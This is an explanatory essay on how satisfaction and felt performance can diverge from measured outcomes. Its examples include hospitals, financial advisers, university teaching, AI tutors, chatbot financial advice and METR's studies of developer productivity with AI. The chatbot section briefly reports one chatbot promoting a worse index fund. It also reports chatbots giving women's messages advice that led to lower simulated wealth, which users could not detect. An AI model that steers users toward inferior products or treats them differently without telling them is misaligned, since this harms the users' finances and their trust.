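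Some of the studies with positive results compare hospitals instead of individual patients. Trinh and colleagues cite one study that linked higher satisfaction to fewer readmissions, and another in which hospitals with higher scores had fewer deaths after surgery. However, a study of 373 practice sites found no significant link between patients' experiences and clinical outcomes. Goodrich and Lazenby (2022), in *Elements of patient satisfaction*, describe a study that linked satisfaction to lower hospital mortality but not to complications or readmissions. They also counted 22 satisfaction questionnaires in 30 articles, so studies that appear to disagree may have measured different things.

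Comparing hospitals evens out the generous and strict raters, but hospitals still serve different people.

### Ambulances as a form of random assignment

*Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2019; a different Doyle) avoids this problem for emergencies. Many areas of the United States have several ambulance companies, and the one that answers a call depends largely on rotation or on which crew is free. The companies also tend to take patients to different hospitals. In New York, private non-profit ambulances took 29% of patients who lived near a public hospital to that hospital, while the fire department's ambulances took 64%. Two neighbours with the same emergency can therefore end up in different hospitals for reasons that have little to do with their health.

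For each ambulance company, the researchers averaged the satisfaction scores of the hospitals to which it took its other patients. They used this average to predict the score of the hospital where each patient arrived, then tested whether patients with a higher predicted score did better. They compared people from the same postal code, picked up from a similar place, with the same diagnosis. The sample covered 546,700 Medicare admissions between 2008 and 2012 for conditions that leave little choice about going to hospital, such as strokes and broken hips. The satisfaction scores came from earlier surveys of other patients, so a patient's own mood or illness could not affect both the score and the outcome.

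The table shows the change, in percentage points, for a hospital that scored ten points (about two standard deviations) higher. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Average | Ordinary comparison | Ambulance comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 15.0% | −1.1 | −2.1 (−3.5 to −0.7) |
| Death within 30 days | 17.0% | −0.5 | −0.6 (−2.1 to 1.0) |
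| Death within a year | 37.2% | −0.6 | −2.8 (−5.0 to −0.6) |

Patients taken to higher-scoring hospitals had fewer readmissions and were less likely to die within a year. For deaths within 30 days, the data were consistent with anything from a clear benefit to a small harm. The effects were larger than in the ordinary comparison, which would be expected if better hospitals received sicker patients, though chance could explain part of the gap. In a separate analysis of heart attack, pneumonia and heart failure patients, deaths within a year were 6.3 percentage points lower, against an average of 41%, with a wide interval of about 1 to 11 points.

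The assignment was not perfectly random. Patients whose ambulances tended to go to high-scoring hospitals were 1.3 percentage points less likely to have dementia and 8.2 points more likely to travel with advanced life support. The researchers adjusted all their estimates for the ambulance differences. When they also adjusted for existing illnesses, the estimates barely changed, at −2.0 for readmission and −2.7 for deaths within a year. Unmeasured differences may remain.

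Doyle and colleagues also tested whether the satisfaction score added anything to other measures by putting it into one calculation with the hospital's record of giving recommended treatments, its death rate and its readmission rate. The satisfaction estimates shrank to −1.6 for readmission and −2.1 for deaths within a year, and both intervals then just included zero. The score was a useful sign of a better hospital, but it probably overlaps partly with the other measures.

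These findings do not directly contradict the 2012 study. Fenton and colleagues compared the risk of death in satisfied and dissatisfied people, mostly living at home and with an average age of 48. Doyle and colleagues asked whether older emergency patients do better in hospitals that other patients liked. The ambulance evidence is more relevant to choosing a hospital and much less open to confounding.

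### What raising the score would do

Patients taken to different hospitals by ambulance get different nurses, surgeons, equipment and routines, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of satisfaction scores. Goodrich and Lazenby report studies that linked higher satisfaction to better nurse staffing and to cleaner buildings. As with faster pain relief and redecorated wards, one way of raising the score may do more for survival than another. The ambulance data end in 2012, the year before Medicare began paying hospitals partly by their scores, when hospitals had less reason to try to raise them.

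Evidence on deliberate attempts to improve is thin. *The impact of patient feedback on the medical performance of qualified doctors* (Baines, Regan de Bere and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 20 studies of what happens when doctors receive feedback from patients. In 12 of them, the evidence was doctors' own reports that they had changed or intended to. Six measured a change in behaviour, and none reported an improvement in patients' health. Feedback could still be useful, because few of the studies may have looked that far ahead. The only randomised trial among the 20 involved 36 trainee paediatricians, half of whom received feedback and coaching. Patients' ratings rose in both groups, with no significant overall difference between them, so the trial could not show that the programme raised ratings, let alone improved health.

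Trinh and colleagues point out that nobody could ethically assign patients to be dissatisfied. But hospitals could randomly assign something that tends to raise satisfaction, such as communication coaching, and then count readmissions and deaths. A trial would need about 4,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one-year deaths from 37.2% to 34.4%, the size of the ambulance estimate, and more if it assigned whole wards. That assumes the coaching raised the score by ten points and that the rise brought all the benefits that go with being a better hospital. If the coaching raised the score by two points and brought a fifth of the benefit, the trial would need about 25 times as many patients.

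## Client satisfaction with financial advisers and investment returns

Investment returns seem to provide an easier check on satisfaction than deaths do. Banks record each client's returns daily, in money, so a researcher with access to the accounts can compare thousands of advisers. Clients see the same figures on their statements but can seldom tell from them whether an adviser has helped.

Clients find it hard to judge an adviser by the returns they get, partly because the market moves everyone's money at once. When share prices rise by 10% in a year, almost every client who owns shares makes a gain, and almost every adviser looks competent. Luck makes many of the remaining differences hard to see. Suppose an adviser's clients earn an average of 1.5 percentage points a year less than they would in an index fund, a low-cost fund that holds a little of everything in a market. If the gap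 varies from year to year along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, a client has a 38% chance of beating the index fund in any one year and a 17% chance over ten years. A typical client would need more than 40 years of results to show with 95% confidence that the adviser was trailing the fund. Clients also never see the portfolio they would have held by themselves.

Researchers use a benchmark in place of that missing portfolio:

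shortfall = benchmark return − (return before costs − costs)

A benchmark is a mix of investments that anyone could have bought, with about the same risk as the client's. The risk should be similar because shares tend to earn more than bonds over long periods but fall further in bad years, so an adviser who bought only shares could beat a cautious benchmark without any skill. Suppose the benchmark returns 8% and the adviser's choices also return 8% before costs of 2%. The client ends up 2 points behind the benchmark, but the statement shows a 6% gain.

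Costs are the most predictable part of this sum, and they compound. The table follows 100,000 that earns 5% a year before costs.

| Yearly cost | After 1 year | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 104,800 | 408,000 |
| 1.5% | 103,500 | 281,000 |
| 2.7% | 102,300 | 198,000 |

The gap between the top two rows is 1,300 in the first year, which the market's movement in an ordinary week could hide. After 30 years it is about 127,000, or 41% of what the cheaper investment would have gained. A client who rates an adviser after a meeting, or even after five years, does so long before most of this loss has happened.

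### Clients' ratings and other measures of the same advice

In 2011, the Australian financial regulator, ASIC, compared clients' opinions of retirement advice with those of its own analysts, and it published the results in *Shadow shopping study of retirement advice* (2012). According to the investment website InvestSMART, the participants were 64 people aged 50 to 68 who were seeking advice on their own retirement. Of these, 86% rated the advice as good and 5% as poor, and about 81% said they trusted it a lot. ASIC graded 3% of the advice as good, 58% as adequate and 39% as poor.

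Some of this gap comes from the labels, since a client might call advice good that an analyst would call adequate. But if the analysts graded one piece of advice per client, 25 clients received advice that the analysts thought was poor. Only nine clients did not rate their advice as good, so at least 16 must have rated advice as good that the analysts thought was poor. The grades are expert judgement, however, and do not show how the clients' investments later performed.

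Few studies measure satisfaction and returns on the same clients. *Client Involvement in Expert Advice* (Hackethal, Laudenbach and colleagues, 2018) came close, using records from a large German bank. German law has required written minutes of advice meetings since 2010, and the researchers linked the minutes of about 17,000 meetings to the accounts of 6,204 clients. Advisers normally recommended funds from a standard list. All of these funds were actively managed, meaning a manager picks investments in the hope of beating the market. About 8% of clients suggested an idea of their own at least once, such as a particular share, and advisers tended to go along with it.

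The clients with ideas earned no better returns after fees than other clients, but the swings in their portfolios were 0.5 percentage points larger, against an average of about 6%. This lowered their Sharpe ratio, the return above a safe interest rate divided by the size of the swings, by about 13%. The bank had asked 1,618 of the clients how likely they were, from 0 to 10, to recommend it, and the clients with ideas were as satisfied as the rest.

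Hackethal and colleagues compare these clients with patients who insist on antibiotics for a virus. The clients may have liked getting what they asked for enough to make up for the lower benefit, or they may not have noticed the difference. The bank's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The survey result is also fairly weak evidence, because if 8% of the surveyed clients had ideas too, it depends on only about 130 people. The question was about the bank, not the adviser, and clients were not randomly assigned to have ideas.

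### Visits by pretend clients

Clients differ in what they ask for and how much they know, so it is hard to tell how much an adviser is to blame for a poor portfolio. To address this, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, had trained visitors follow scripts and pose as ordinary people with retirement savings to invest. They made more than 250 visits to advisers in and around Boston. In half of the visits, the visitor pretended to hold a mistaken belief (Schoar 2015). Some wanted to buy whatever had recently risen, and others kept their savings in their employer's shares. Other visitors arrived with a sensible portfolio of low-fee, diversified index funds.

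On average, the advisers failed to correct the mistakes, and they seemed to encourage them when this helped sell an expensive product. They recommended index funds in only 7.5% of sessions and pushed strongly for actively managed funds in 50%, even to visitors who already had a good portfolio. When they mentioned fees, they usually played them down. Advisers with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client first, gave better advice than those registered only as brokers, although the two groups may also differ in other ways.

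The audit covers one American city, and its visitors invested no money, so it measures the quality of advice at a first meeting, not returns. Hackethal and colleagues nevertheless list it among several studies in which poor advice did little to reduce people's willingness to keep following their adviser. If that holds for real clients, a high rate of returning clients would be weak evidence of good advice.

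### What Canadian accounts show

Account records can supply the returns that the audit lacks. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, obtained them from four Canadian financial firms that together had more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients. The average client paid nearly 2.7% a year in fees, the cost in the bottom row of the table above. Before costs, the advisers' choices did not detectably beat the benchmarks and may have done slightly worse. After costs, the average invested dollar trailed the most detailed benchmark by 3.3 percentage points a year (interval 1.3 to 5.4, calculated from the published test statistic) and the simplest by 2.5 points (interval 0.3 to 4.6). On the most detailed benchmark, the researchers estimated that no adviser had enough skill to cover the costs.

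Clients could have bought a similar service more cheaply. A life-cycle fund holds a ready-made mix of shares and bonds and moves towards bonds as retirement approaches. In the version of their paper published in 2017, Foerster and colleagues estimated that advised portfolios cost 2.5% a year, 1.5 percentage points more than life-cycle funds.

Clients got little tailoring for the extra money they paid. Their age, income, tolerance for risk and other characteristics explained only 13% of the variation in how much they held in shares. Adding the identity of the adviser raised this to 32%. Similar clients might have chosen the same advisers, so the researchers also followed clients who had to move because their adviser died, retired or left the business. The adviser still mattered a good deal. The best predictor of the share of risky investments in a client's portfolio was the share in the adviser's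 own portfolio. Clients see only their own portfolios, so advice that an adviser gives to nearly everyone can easily feel personal.

### Advisers who follow their own advice

Schoar and her colleagues put much of the blame on conflicts of interest, since many advisers earn commissions on the funds they sell. Several governments have acted on the same view, including Australia and the United Kingdom, which banned such commissions. But if conflicts were the whole explanation, advisers would presumably buy cheaper funds for themselves.

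*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) compares the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers at two Canadian firms with those of 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013. The advisers' own funds charged 2.43% a year on average, and their clients' funds charged 2.36%. Both groups trailed the benchmarks by about 3 percentage points a year. Like their clients, the advisers chased recent winners, traded often and diversified too little. Where an adviser's purchases differed from the clients', the adviser's funds tended to be more expensive.

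Most of these advisers seem to have believed in what they sold. They kept buying expensive funds for themselves after they left the industry, when they had no clients to persuade by example. The average adviser would have earned more by copying the clients' investments.

Linnainmaa and colleagues do not rule out that some advisers act on conflicts of interest, that advisers in other countries behave differently, or that a firm could profit by hiring people who sincerely favour expensive funds. The last possibility fits these two firms poorly, because their advisers were independent franchisees whom the firms barely screened. Canadian financial firms paid for part of the research. They stood to benefit from the finding that advisers are sincere, but probably not from the finding that clients lose 3 points a year.

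Satisfaction scores are harder to interpret when advisers are sincere. A client who rates an adviser as honest may well be right, and may judge honesty better than skill, because an adviser's manner can't reveal what the adviser doesn't know. A trust score could therefore be an accurate measure of the adviser's honesty and still be of very little use for judging the portfolio.

### The case for satisfied clients

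*Money Doctors* (2015), by Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, makes the best-known case for paying such advisers. In their model, people find shares frightening, and a trusted adviser calms them enough to invest, much as a doctor gets an anxious patient through a treatment. Clients will pay for this even if the adviser never beats the market. The model also predicts that advisers will pander to clients who want fashionable investments, because that brings in fees.

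Comparing clients' returns with those of a low-cost benchmark fund can understate the benefit of having an adviser, because many people would never have bought that fund on their own. In the Canadian survey data that Foerster and colleagues used, households without an adviser kept 57% of their financial assets in bank accounts and similar safe assets, compared with 37% for households with one. For someone who would otherwise use a savings account, a share fund with high fees could still be an improvement.

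The advised households were also richer and better educated, so the survey alone cannot show that advisers made the difference. Foerster and colleagues looked for a change in the supply of advisers that did not affect demand for them. In 2001, every Canadian province except Quebec began to require mutual fund dealers to register and meet new financial standards, which made advisers scarcer. Households' use of advisers fell by roughly 10% compared with Quebec. The researchers estimated from the accompanying change in investments that an adviser raised the share of risky assets by 30 percentage points among the affected households.

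If shares earn 6 percentage points a year more than safe assets, holding an extra 30% of a portfolio in shares adds 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points a year to its expected return. The advised portfolios cost 1.7 points a year more than a life-cycle fund in this version of the paper, so fees used up nearly all of the expected gain, leaving clients about 0.1 points a year for considerably more risk.

Cole, Meeuwis and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Advisors and Retirees' Risk-Taking*, found that more than 37,000 advised Canadian retirees kept 60% to 70% of their money in shares into their eighties, about twice the proportion held by retirees without advisers. In the researchers' model of saving and spending in retirement, people without an adviser are too pessimistic about shares. An adviser who corrects this pessimism is worth a fee of 0.6% a year if shares perform as they have in the past, or 1.5%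 if judged by the households' own more pessimistic beliefs. Only the higher figure matches the extra 1.5 percentage points that advised portfolios cost in the published Canadian estimates. The result also depends on the assumption that pessimism keeps other retirees out of shares.

There is also some evidence that longer-term clients are calmer. Cole and colleagues found that clients who had been with an adviser for longer were less likely to buy or sell in reaction to recent market swings. This could be the adviser's influence, or nervous clients could have left earlier. Account records show what clients traded but not how anxious they felt, so the client's own report is probably the best measure of peace of mind. Clients will still find it hard to say whether that peace of mind is worth the price if they think of the price as 1,300 a year rather than 127,000 over 30 years.

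Saving more can also make up for fees. A person who saves 5,000 a year for 30 years, with 5% growth and a 0.2% fee, ends up with about 321,000. With a 1.5% fee, the same person would have to save about 6,220 a year to reach that sum. An adviser who charges the higher fee and persuades the client to save 24% more therefore leaves the client with the same final sum but about 1,220 a year less to spend in the meantime. Cole and colleagues cite research in which the most successful advisers got clients to invest more over time, but it is unclear whether many advisers achieve a 24% increase.

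Trust may also be necessary for good advice to have any effect. Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2011) reported on a German field study in which customers were offered unbiased advice but did not listen to it. An adviser whom people like and follow could therefore do them more good than a better one whom they ignore. The bank study by Hackethal and colleagues is consistent with this, since clients who accepted the bank's expensive standard funds got a better balance of risk and return than those who brought their own ideas. The argument that satisfied clients are well served is therefore strong for people who would otherwise leave their savings in cash or gamble on single shares, but weak for people who would have bought a cheap fund anyway, and satisfaction scores do not distinguish between the two groups.

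### Financial advice from AI

Chatbots could remove much of the cost of financial advice, and MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes a test of how good their advice is. Taha Choukhmane, Tim de Silva and two colleagues asked 1,000 people to write messages to a chatbot describing their situation and asking how much to save and how to invest. They then simulated people earning, losing jobs and paying taxes from age 22 to about 90. At each stage, they sent ChatGPT 5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash the messages that real people in a similar position had written, and turned the answers into financial decisions.

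The chatbots' advice was closer to standard economic models than people's actual behaviour is. They told users to save during their working lives, invest heavily in diversified share funds and reduce that proportion after the age of 45. They also raised matters that users had left out: only 20% of people mentioned saving, but 76% of the answers did. The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. According to Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, the chatbots told people who had lost a job to cut their spending too sharply, even if they had savings. They also let the mix of investments drift when they should have adjusted it.

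Messages to the AI from people who knew little about finance led to 4.1% less simulated wealth at age 60 than messages from those who knew more, and messages from people who had never asked AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less than those from experienced users. Women's messages led to 4.1% less wealth than men's. About two thirds of this gender gap came from how the messages were written, and the rest appeared when the researchers labelled the same message as coming from a woman. Some of the gender gap could be sensible, since women live longer and may want less risk, but users could not have known about it from their own conversations.

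The researchers observed the messages, the chatbots' answers and what people currently save, but they simulated the lifetimes, including jobs, market returns and final wealth. Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, reports that many of the simulated people retired with more than $1 million, whereas about 40% of the people who wrote the messages had less than $10,000 in savings. This contrast exaggerates the effect of the advice because it compares wealth at the end of a career with the savings of people of many ages.

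The virtual people also do everything the chatbot recommends. They never sell in a panic or ignore an answer they dislike, whereas the German customers ignored unbiased advice. The simulation therefore assumes that people follow advice, which is what a money doctor is supposed to help them do. Choukhmane told Vereckey that little is known about whether people act on what AI tells them, and de Silva wants to study this next. He also pointed out to Blumberg that chatbot makers may have an incentive to steer people towards certain products, and in one experiment a chatbot did promote a worse index fund.

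Agreement with an economic model is itself a proxy for benefit, and it depends on which model researchers choose. The advised Canadians held 60% to 70% in shares, and life-cycle funds cut retirees' holdings to about half that. But Cole and colleagues found that, in a standard model, the Canadians' allocation suited a moderately cautious household with a modest pension pot. A chatbot that recommended either amount could match one of these benchmarks but not the other.

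## Felt and measured performance in teaching and work

Felt and measured performance are easier to compare in classrooms and offices than in investment advice. Advice can take decades to pay off, and researchers can seldom assign clients to advisers at random. A university can randomly assign students to classes and test them within weeks, and a researcher can time a programmer's work over an afternoon. The students and programmers can also estimate how much they learned or how much time they saved.

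### Professors' ratings and students' later marks

The US Air Force Academy comes close to running such an experiment every year, because its registrar randomly assigns students to sections of compulsory courses. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied the records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007, focusing on introductory calculus. Every calculus professor taught the same syllabus, and every student sat the same exams. The professors divided the marking by question, with one marking question 1 for the whole course and another marking question 2, so lenient markers could not favour their own students.

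All the students, including humanities majors, then had to take courses that build on calculus, such as physics, statistics and aeronautics. Carrell and West could therefore estimate each calculus professor's effect on marks in calculus and, separately, on marks in the later courses.

On all six rating questions for which they report results, professors with higher ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus and worse in later courses. For the question about how much students had learned, a rating one point higher went with an effect on calculus marks that was 0.59 standard deviations higher and an effect on later marks that was 0.47 lower, measured against the spread of effects across all the professors. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings and the seventh-best effect on calculus marks.

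Carrell and West could only speculate about the reasons. Professors see the exam in advance, so they can spend class time on what it covers. Less experienced professors may do this more, while experienced ones teach the subject more broadly. Compared with newer colleagues, professors with more than three years' experience had an effect 0.79 standard deviations lower on calculus marks and 0.66 higher on later marks. But students who were disappointed with their calculus mark may also have worked harder afterwards, in which case the low-rated professors deserve less credit for the later marks.

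The effects are small for any one student. A professor one standard deviation better than average raises marks by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is less than one mark out of 100. The evidence that success in calculus harms later work is also weaker than it first appears. When Carrell and West ranked the professors by each effect, the rankings had a correlation of −0.68, but the variances in their main model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, which they could not distinguish from zero. In an earlier summary covering all subjects, they called ratings "poor predictors" of later marks, which is a milder claim than a negative link. It is still a problem for universities that use ratings to decide promotions, because it makes ratings a poor guide to lasting learning.

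By contrast, hospitals with higher scores had better outcomes in the ambulance study by Doyle and colleagues. The timing of the ratings may explain part of the difference. A hospital patient can notice slow or careless treatment as it happens, but students rate their calculus professor before taking any course that depends on calculus.

### Feeling of learning in physics classes

Students can misjudge their learning even within a single class. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, asked Harvard students how much they had learned from a class, then immediately tested them on it.

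The researchers ran the experiment in two introductory physics courses with 149 students in all. In week 12, they randomly split each course between two rooms. For a class on forces in balance, students in one room tried to solve problems in small groups before the instructor showed them the solutions, while the other room heard a polished lecture that worked through the same problems. In the next class, on fluids, the rooms swapped methods. Both rooms had the same slides and handouts, and both instructors were experienced lecturers trained in group work. The instructors did not see the tests, which a colleague wrote without seeing the slides.

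Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after group work than after a lecture, but their feeling of having learned was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, a typical student from the group-work class scored higher than about 68% of the lecture students on the test but lower than about 71% of them on the feeling of learning. Students also rated the lecturing more highly and were keener to have all their physics classes taught that way. Every student rated one class of each kind, so differences in how generously students rate cannot explain the result, though they might in the studies of patients.

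Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the group-work classes disjointed, 14 felt frustrated or confused, and 10 worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. They concluded that students took the smoothness of the lecture as a sign of learning and their own struggle as a sign of failure.

Their survey data fit this explanation. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively felt they had learned 0.51 standard deviations more, and once the researchers allowed for this, the type of class made no significant difference to how much students felt they had learned. But students could have called an instructor effective because they felt they had learned a lot. An earlier experiment that the researchers cite provides better evidence. Students watched a five-minute video of either a fluent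 or a hesitant lecturer. Those who saw the fluent lecturer thought they would remember more, but they remembered no more than the others.

Students took the physics test immediately after the class, so it does not show whether the advantage lasted. The Air Force results are a reason to ask whether it did, but earlier research has found benefits from active teaching in many college science courses, which makes a lasting gain more likely.

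In another course that used group work all term, the instructor began with a 20-minute talk on why effort can feel like poor learning. By the end of term, more than 65% of students said their opinion of the method had improved, and 75% said the talk had helped. The course had no comparison group, so some opinions may have improved just because students got used to the method. If the talk did help, an instructor can raise students' opinion of a class by changing what they think the effort means, without changing the teaching.

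### Practising with a chatbot

Unlike group work, a chatbot can make practice easier. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on nearly 1,000 high school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in about 50 classes at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions.

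In each session, students first practised maths problems with their notes and textbook. They were randomly assigned to also have a chatbot much like ChatGPT, a version with instructions, written with teachers' input, that were meant to protect learning, or no AI. Both chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Everyone then took an exam without any help, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper.

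Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students who had no AI, but 17% lower in the exam. Bastani and colleagues concluded that these students had used the chatbot as a crutch. Students with the protective version scored 127% higher in practice than those with no AI, and most of the harm in the exam disappeared. In surveys, students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the protective version overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

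A school that relied on practice marks would have been misled, as would one that relied on students' opinions. Practice marks are a form of task success, but they measured what students could do with a chatbot's help. The harm showed up only in the exam, which measured what students could do alone.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but the concern remains. FutureEd, an education research organisation, describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*. One of its researchers worries that students are giving up the thinking that leads to learning, in writing and science as well as maths.

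Students can enjoy an AI tutor and also learn more from it. KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* describes an experiment with fewer than 200 students in an introductory physics course. With an AI tutor, they learned more than twice as much as in their usual class, in less time, and felt more engaged and motivated. The experiment was small and the students were unusual, but a school that chose the tutor because students liked it would also have chosen the option that taught them more.

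### Explanations without content

A smooth lecture still covers the material, but in *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested explanations with almost no content. They called these "placebic", a term from research by Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people often accept an empty reason for a small inconvenience.

The researchers recruited 189 Americans online and asked them to choose the age at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each one. A random third saw only the answer. Another third also saw a placebic explanation, such as the statement that claiming at 70 brings this person the most money in the long run. The rest also saw an actionable explanation, for example that this person will live a long time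 and should claim later to get larger monthly payments. The researchers wrote both kinds of explanation but presented them as coming from an AI agent.

Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without explanations.

| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |
| Actionable | 2.52 years |

People who had seen actionable explanations did significantly better than those who had seen placebic ones. But the two groups were equally satisfied with the agent (the researchers counted a gap of less than half a point on a seven-point scale as equal), so an organisation could not have used satisfaction scores to choose the better explanations.

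However, the experiment does not show that empty explanations please people. Shymanski and colleagues had expected placebic explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their practice. Actionable explanations also did not clearly beat no explanation on average error, although people who received them earned larger bonuses for accuracy.

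The wording of the questions may matter here too. Answers to the satisfaction questions, which included whether people had enjoyed the agent, had almost no relation to test performance. But people who did better on the test gave higher ratings when asked whether the explanations had helped them understand the cases. The group with actionable explanations also gave somewhat higher ratings on these questions on average, but the difference was too uncertain to show whether the questions can be used to distinguish good explanations from empty ones.

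### Programmers and AI in early 2025

Between February and June 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which programmers were slower with AI but thought they were faster. The tools they used are long out of date, but the experiment is still useful as a record of how people judge their own work, because METR both measured AI's effect on the programmers' speed and asked them for their opinions about it. METR knows of no other study that did both for the same measure.

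Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When AI was allowed, most of them used the code editor Cursor with versions of Anthropic's Claude.

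Some earlier studies counted lines of code or completed tasks, and AI can inflate both without saving time. In this study, the developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI.

| Estimate | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
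| Measured change | +19% |

A task that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but they believed it had taken about 80. The interval for the measured change in time is +2% to +39%, so the slowdown may have been slight, but even +2% is 22 percentage points from the 20% reduction the developers believed they had achieved.

These developers had a good idea of which tasks would be long, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks actually took. The measured times also came largely from their own records. They could therefore report the length of a task fairly well and still be wrong about how AI had changed it, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. The counselled men in Massachusetts had the same difficulty when they looked back, because they could not compare their lives with the ones they would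 have had without counselling.

Becker and colleagues also watched recordings of the developers' screens. With AI allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. The researchers considered whether developers had accepted slower work because it was easier, but found the evidence unclear. If so, the developers may have been right that AI improved their working day but wrong that it made them faster.

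### Newer tools and a harder experiment

METR (2026) reports data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so the data alone do not establish a speed-up.

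METR nevertheless thinks AI was probably saving developers more time than before, and that much of the gain is missing from its data. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard for them to say how long any single task had taken.

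Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 4% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. If the developer submits only the 70, the experiment measures a saving of 4%, but the saving across all 100 tasks is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 60 = 20.8%. The real figures are unknown, but holding back the tasks where AI helps most would still make the measured saving too low.

Refusing to work without AI is a later choice that gives some evidence of benefit. To avoid working without AI, a developer who turns down $50 an hour for work of their own choosing gives up money, which giving a high rating doesn't require. The choice is therefore good evidence that developers value the tools. It is weaker evidence that the tools save time, because developers would also refuse if they wrongly believed that AI made them faster or simply found working with it more pleasant. METR had also cut the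 pay from $150 an hour, and it thinks the cut probably explains some of the refusals.

How much a gap between felt and measured performance matters depends on what counts as a benefit. If AI makes the work less tiring, the developer is better off even if the work takes just as long, but an employer who pays for the tools to get more software may not be.

### What workers say AI adds

Because a controlled experiment had become so hard to run, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded.

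AI's effects on speed and value can differ because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher spends an hour with AI building an interactive chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. The researcher worked ten times as fast, but if the chart is worth no more than an hour of ordinary work, AI added no value. METR therefore considers the value figure closer to what matters, although people find it harder to estimate.

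METR doubts that the gains are as large as people said. Seven respondents claimed on at least two questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could look at the published work of two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Answers to two of the questions should have matched but did not. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers had been in 2025, or because their work is different.

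Respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down developers in the first experiment. Those were experienced developers working on huge projects they knew well, and most respondents were not, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But the difference suggests caution about the figure for 2026.

The survey also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary, which is consistent with a large benefit. METR considers this weak evidence because nobody had to pay, some people offered more than their estimated salary, and METR used an AI model to estimate the salaries.

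### When the gap appears

These experiments suggest that people judge how well they are learning or working partly by how hard it feels. They may underrate a better method because it takes more effort, as with the group work in physics, and may not notice when a tool that removes effort makes them learn less or work more slowly.

In the brief-writing experiment by Kewenig and colleagues, workers who had to plan first spent 28 minutes on their first brief, compared with 16 for the others. They also reported a higher mental workload (4.71 against 3.96 on a ten-point scale) and felt less in control. Everyone then wrote a second brief without the planning steps. Time and reported workload were now about the same in both groups, but those who had planned before still wrote slightly better briefs, by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (interval 0.004 to 0.136). A rating after the first brief would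 have reflected the extra work but not the later benefit.

Effort is not a reliable sign of quality either. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They put in less effort while practising and still wrote better letters later without help. Imai and colleagues found that the relationship between effort and quality depends on the task. In literature reviews, longer exchanges with the AI went with better work (a correlation of 0.55), but in chart-making the better sessions tended to be shorter. Sessions that produced good work with little effort were often those in which the AI asked questions early. In less productive sessions, users spent more effort correcting and redirecting it. An organisation therefore can't correct a satisfaction score by assuming that whatever people find difficult is good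 for them.

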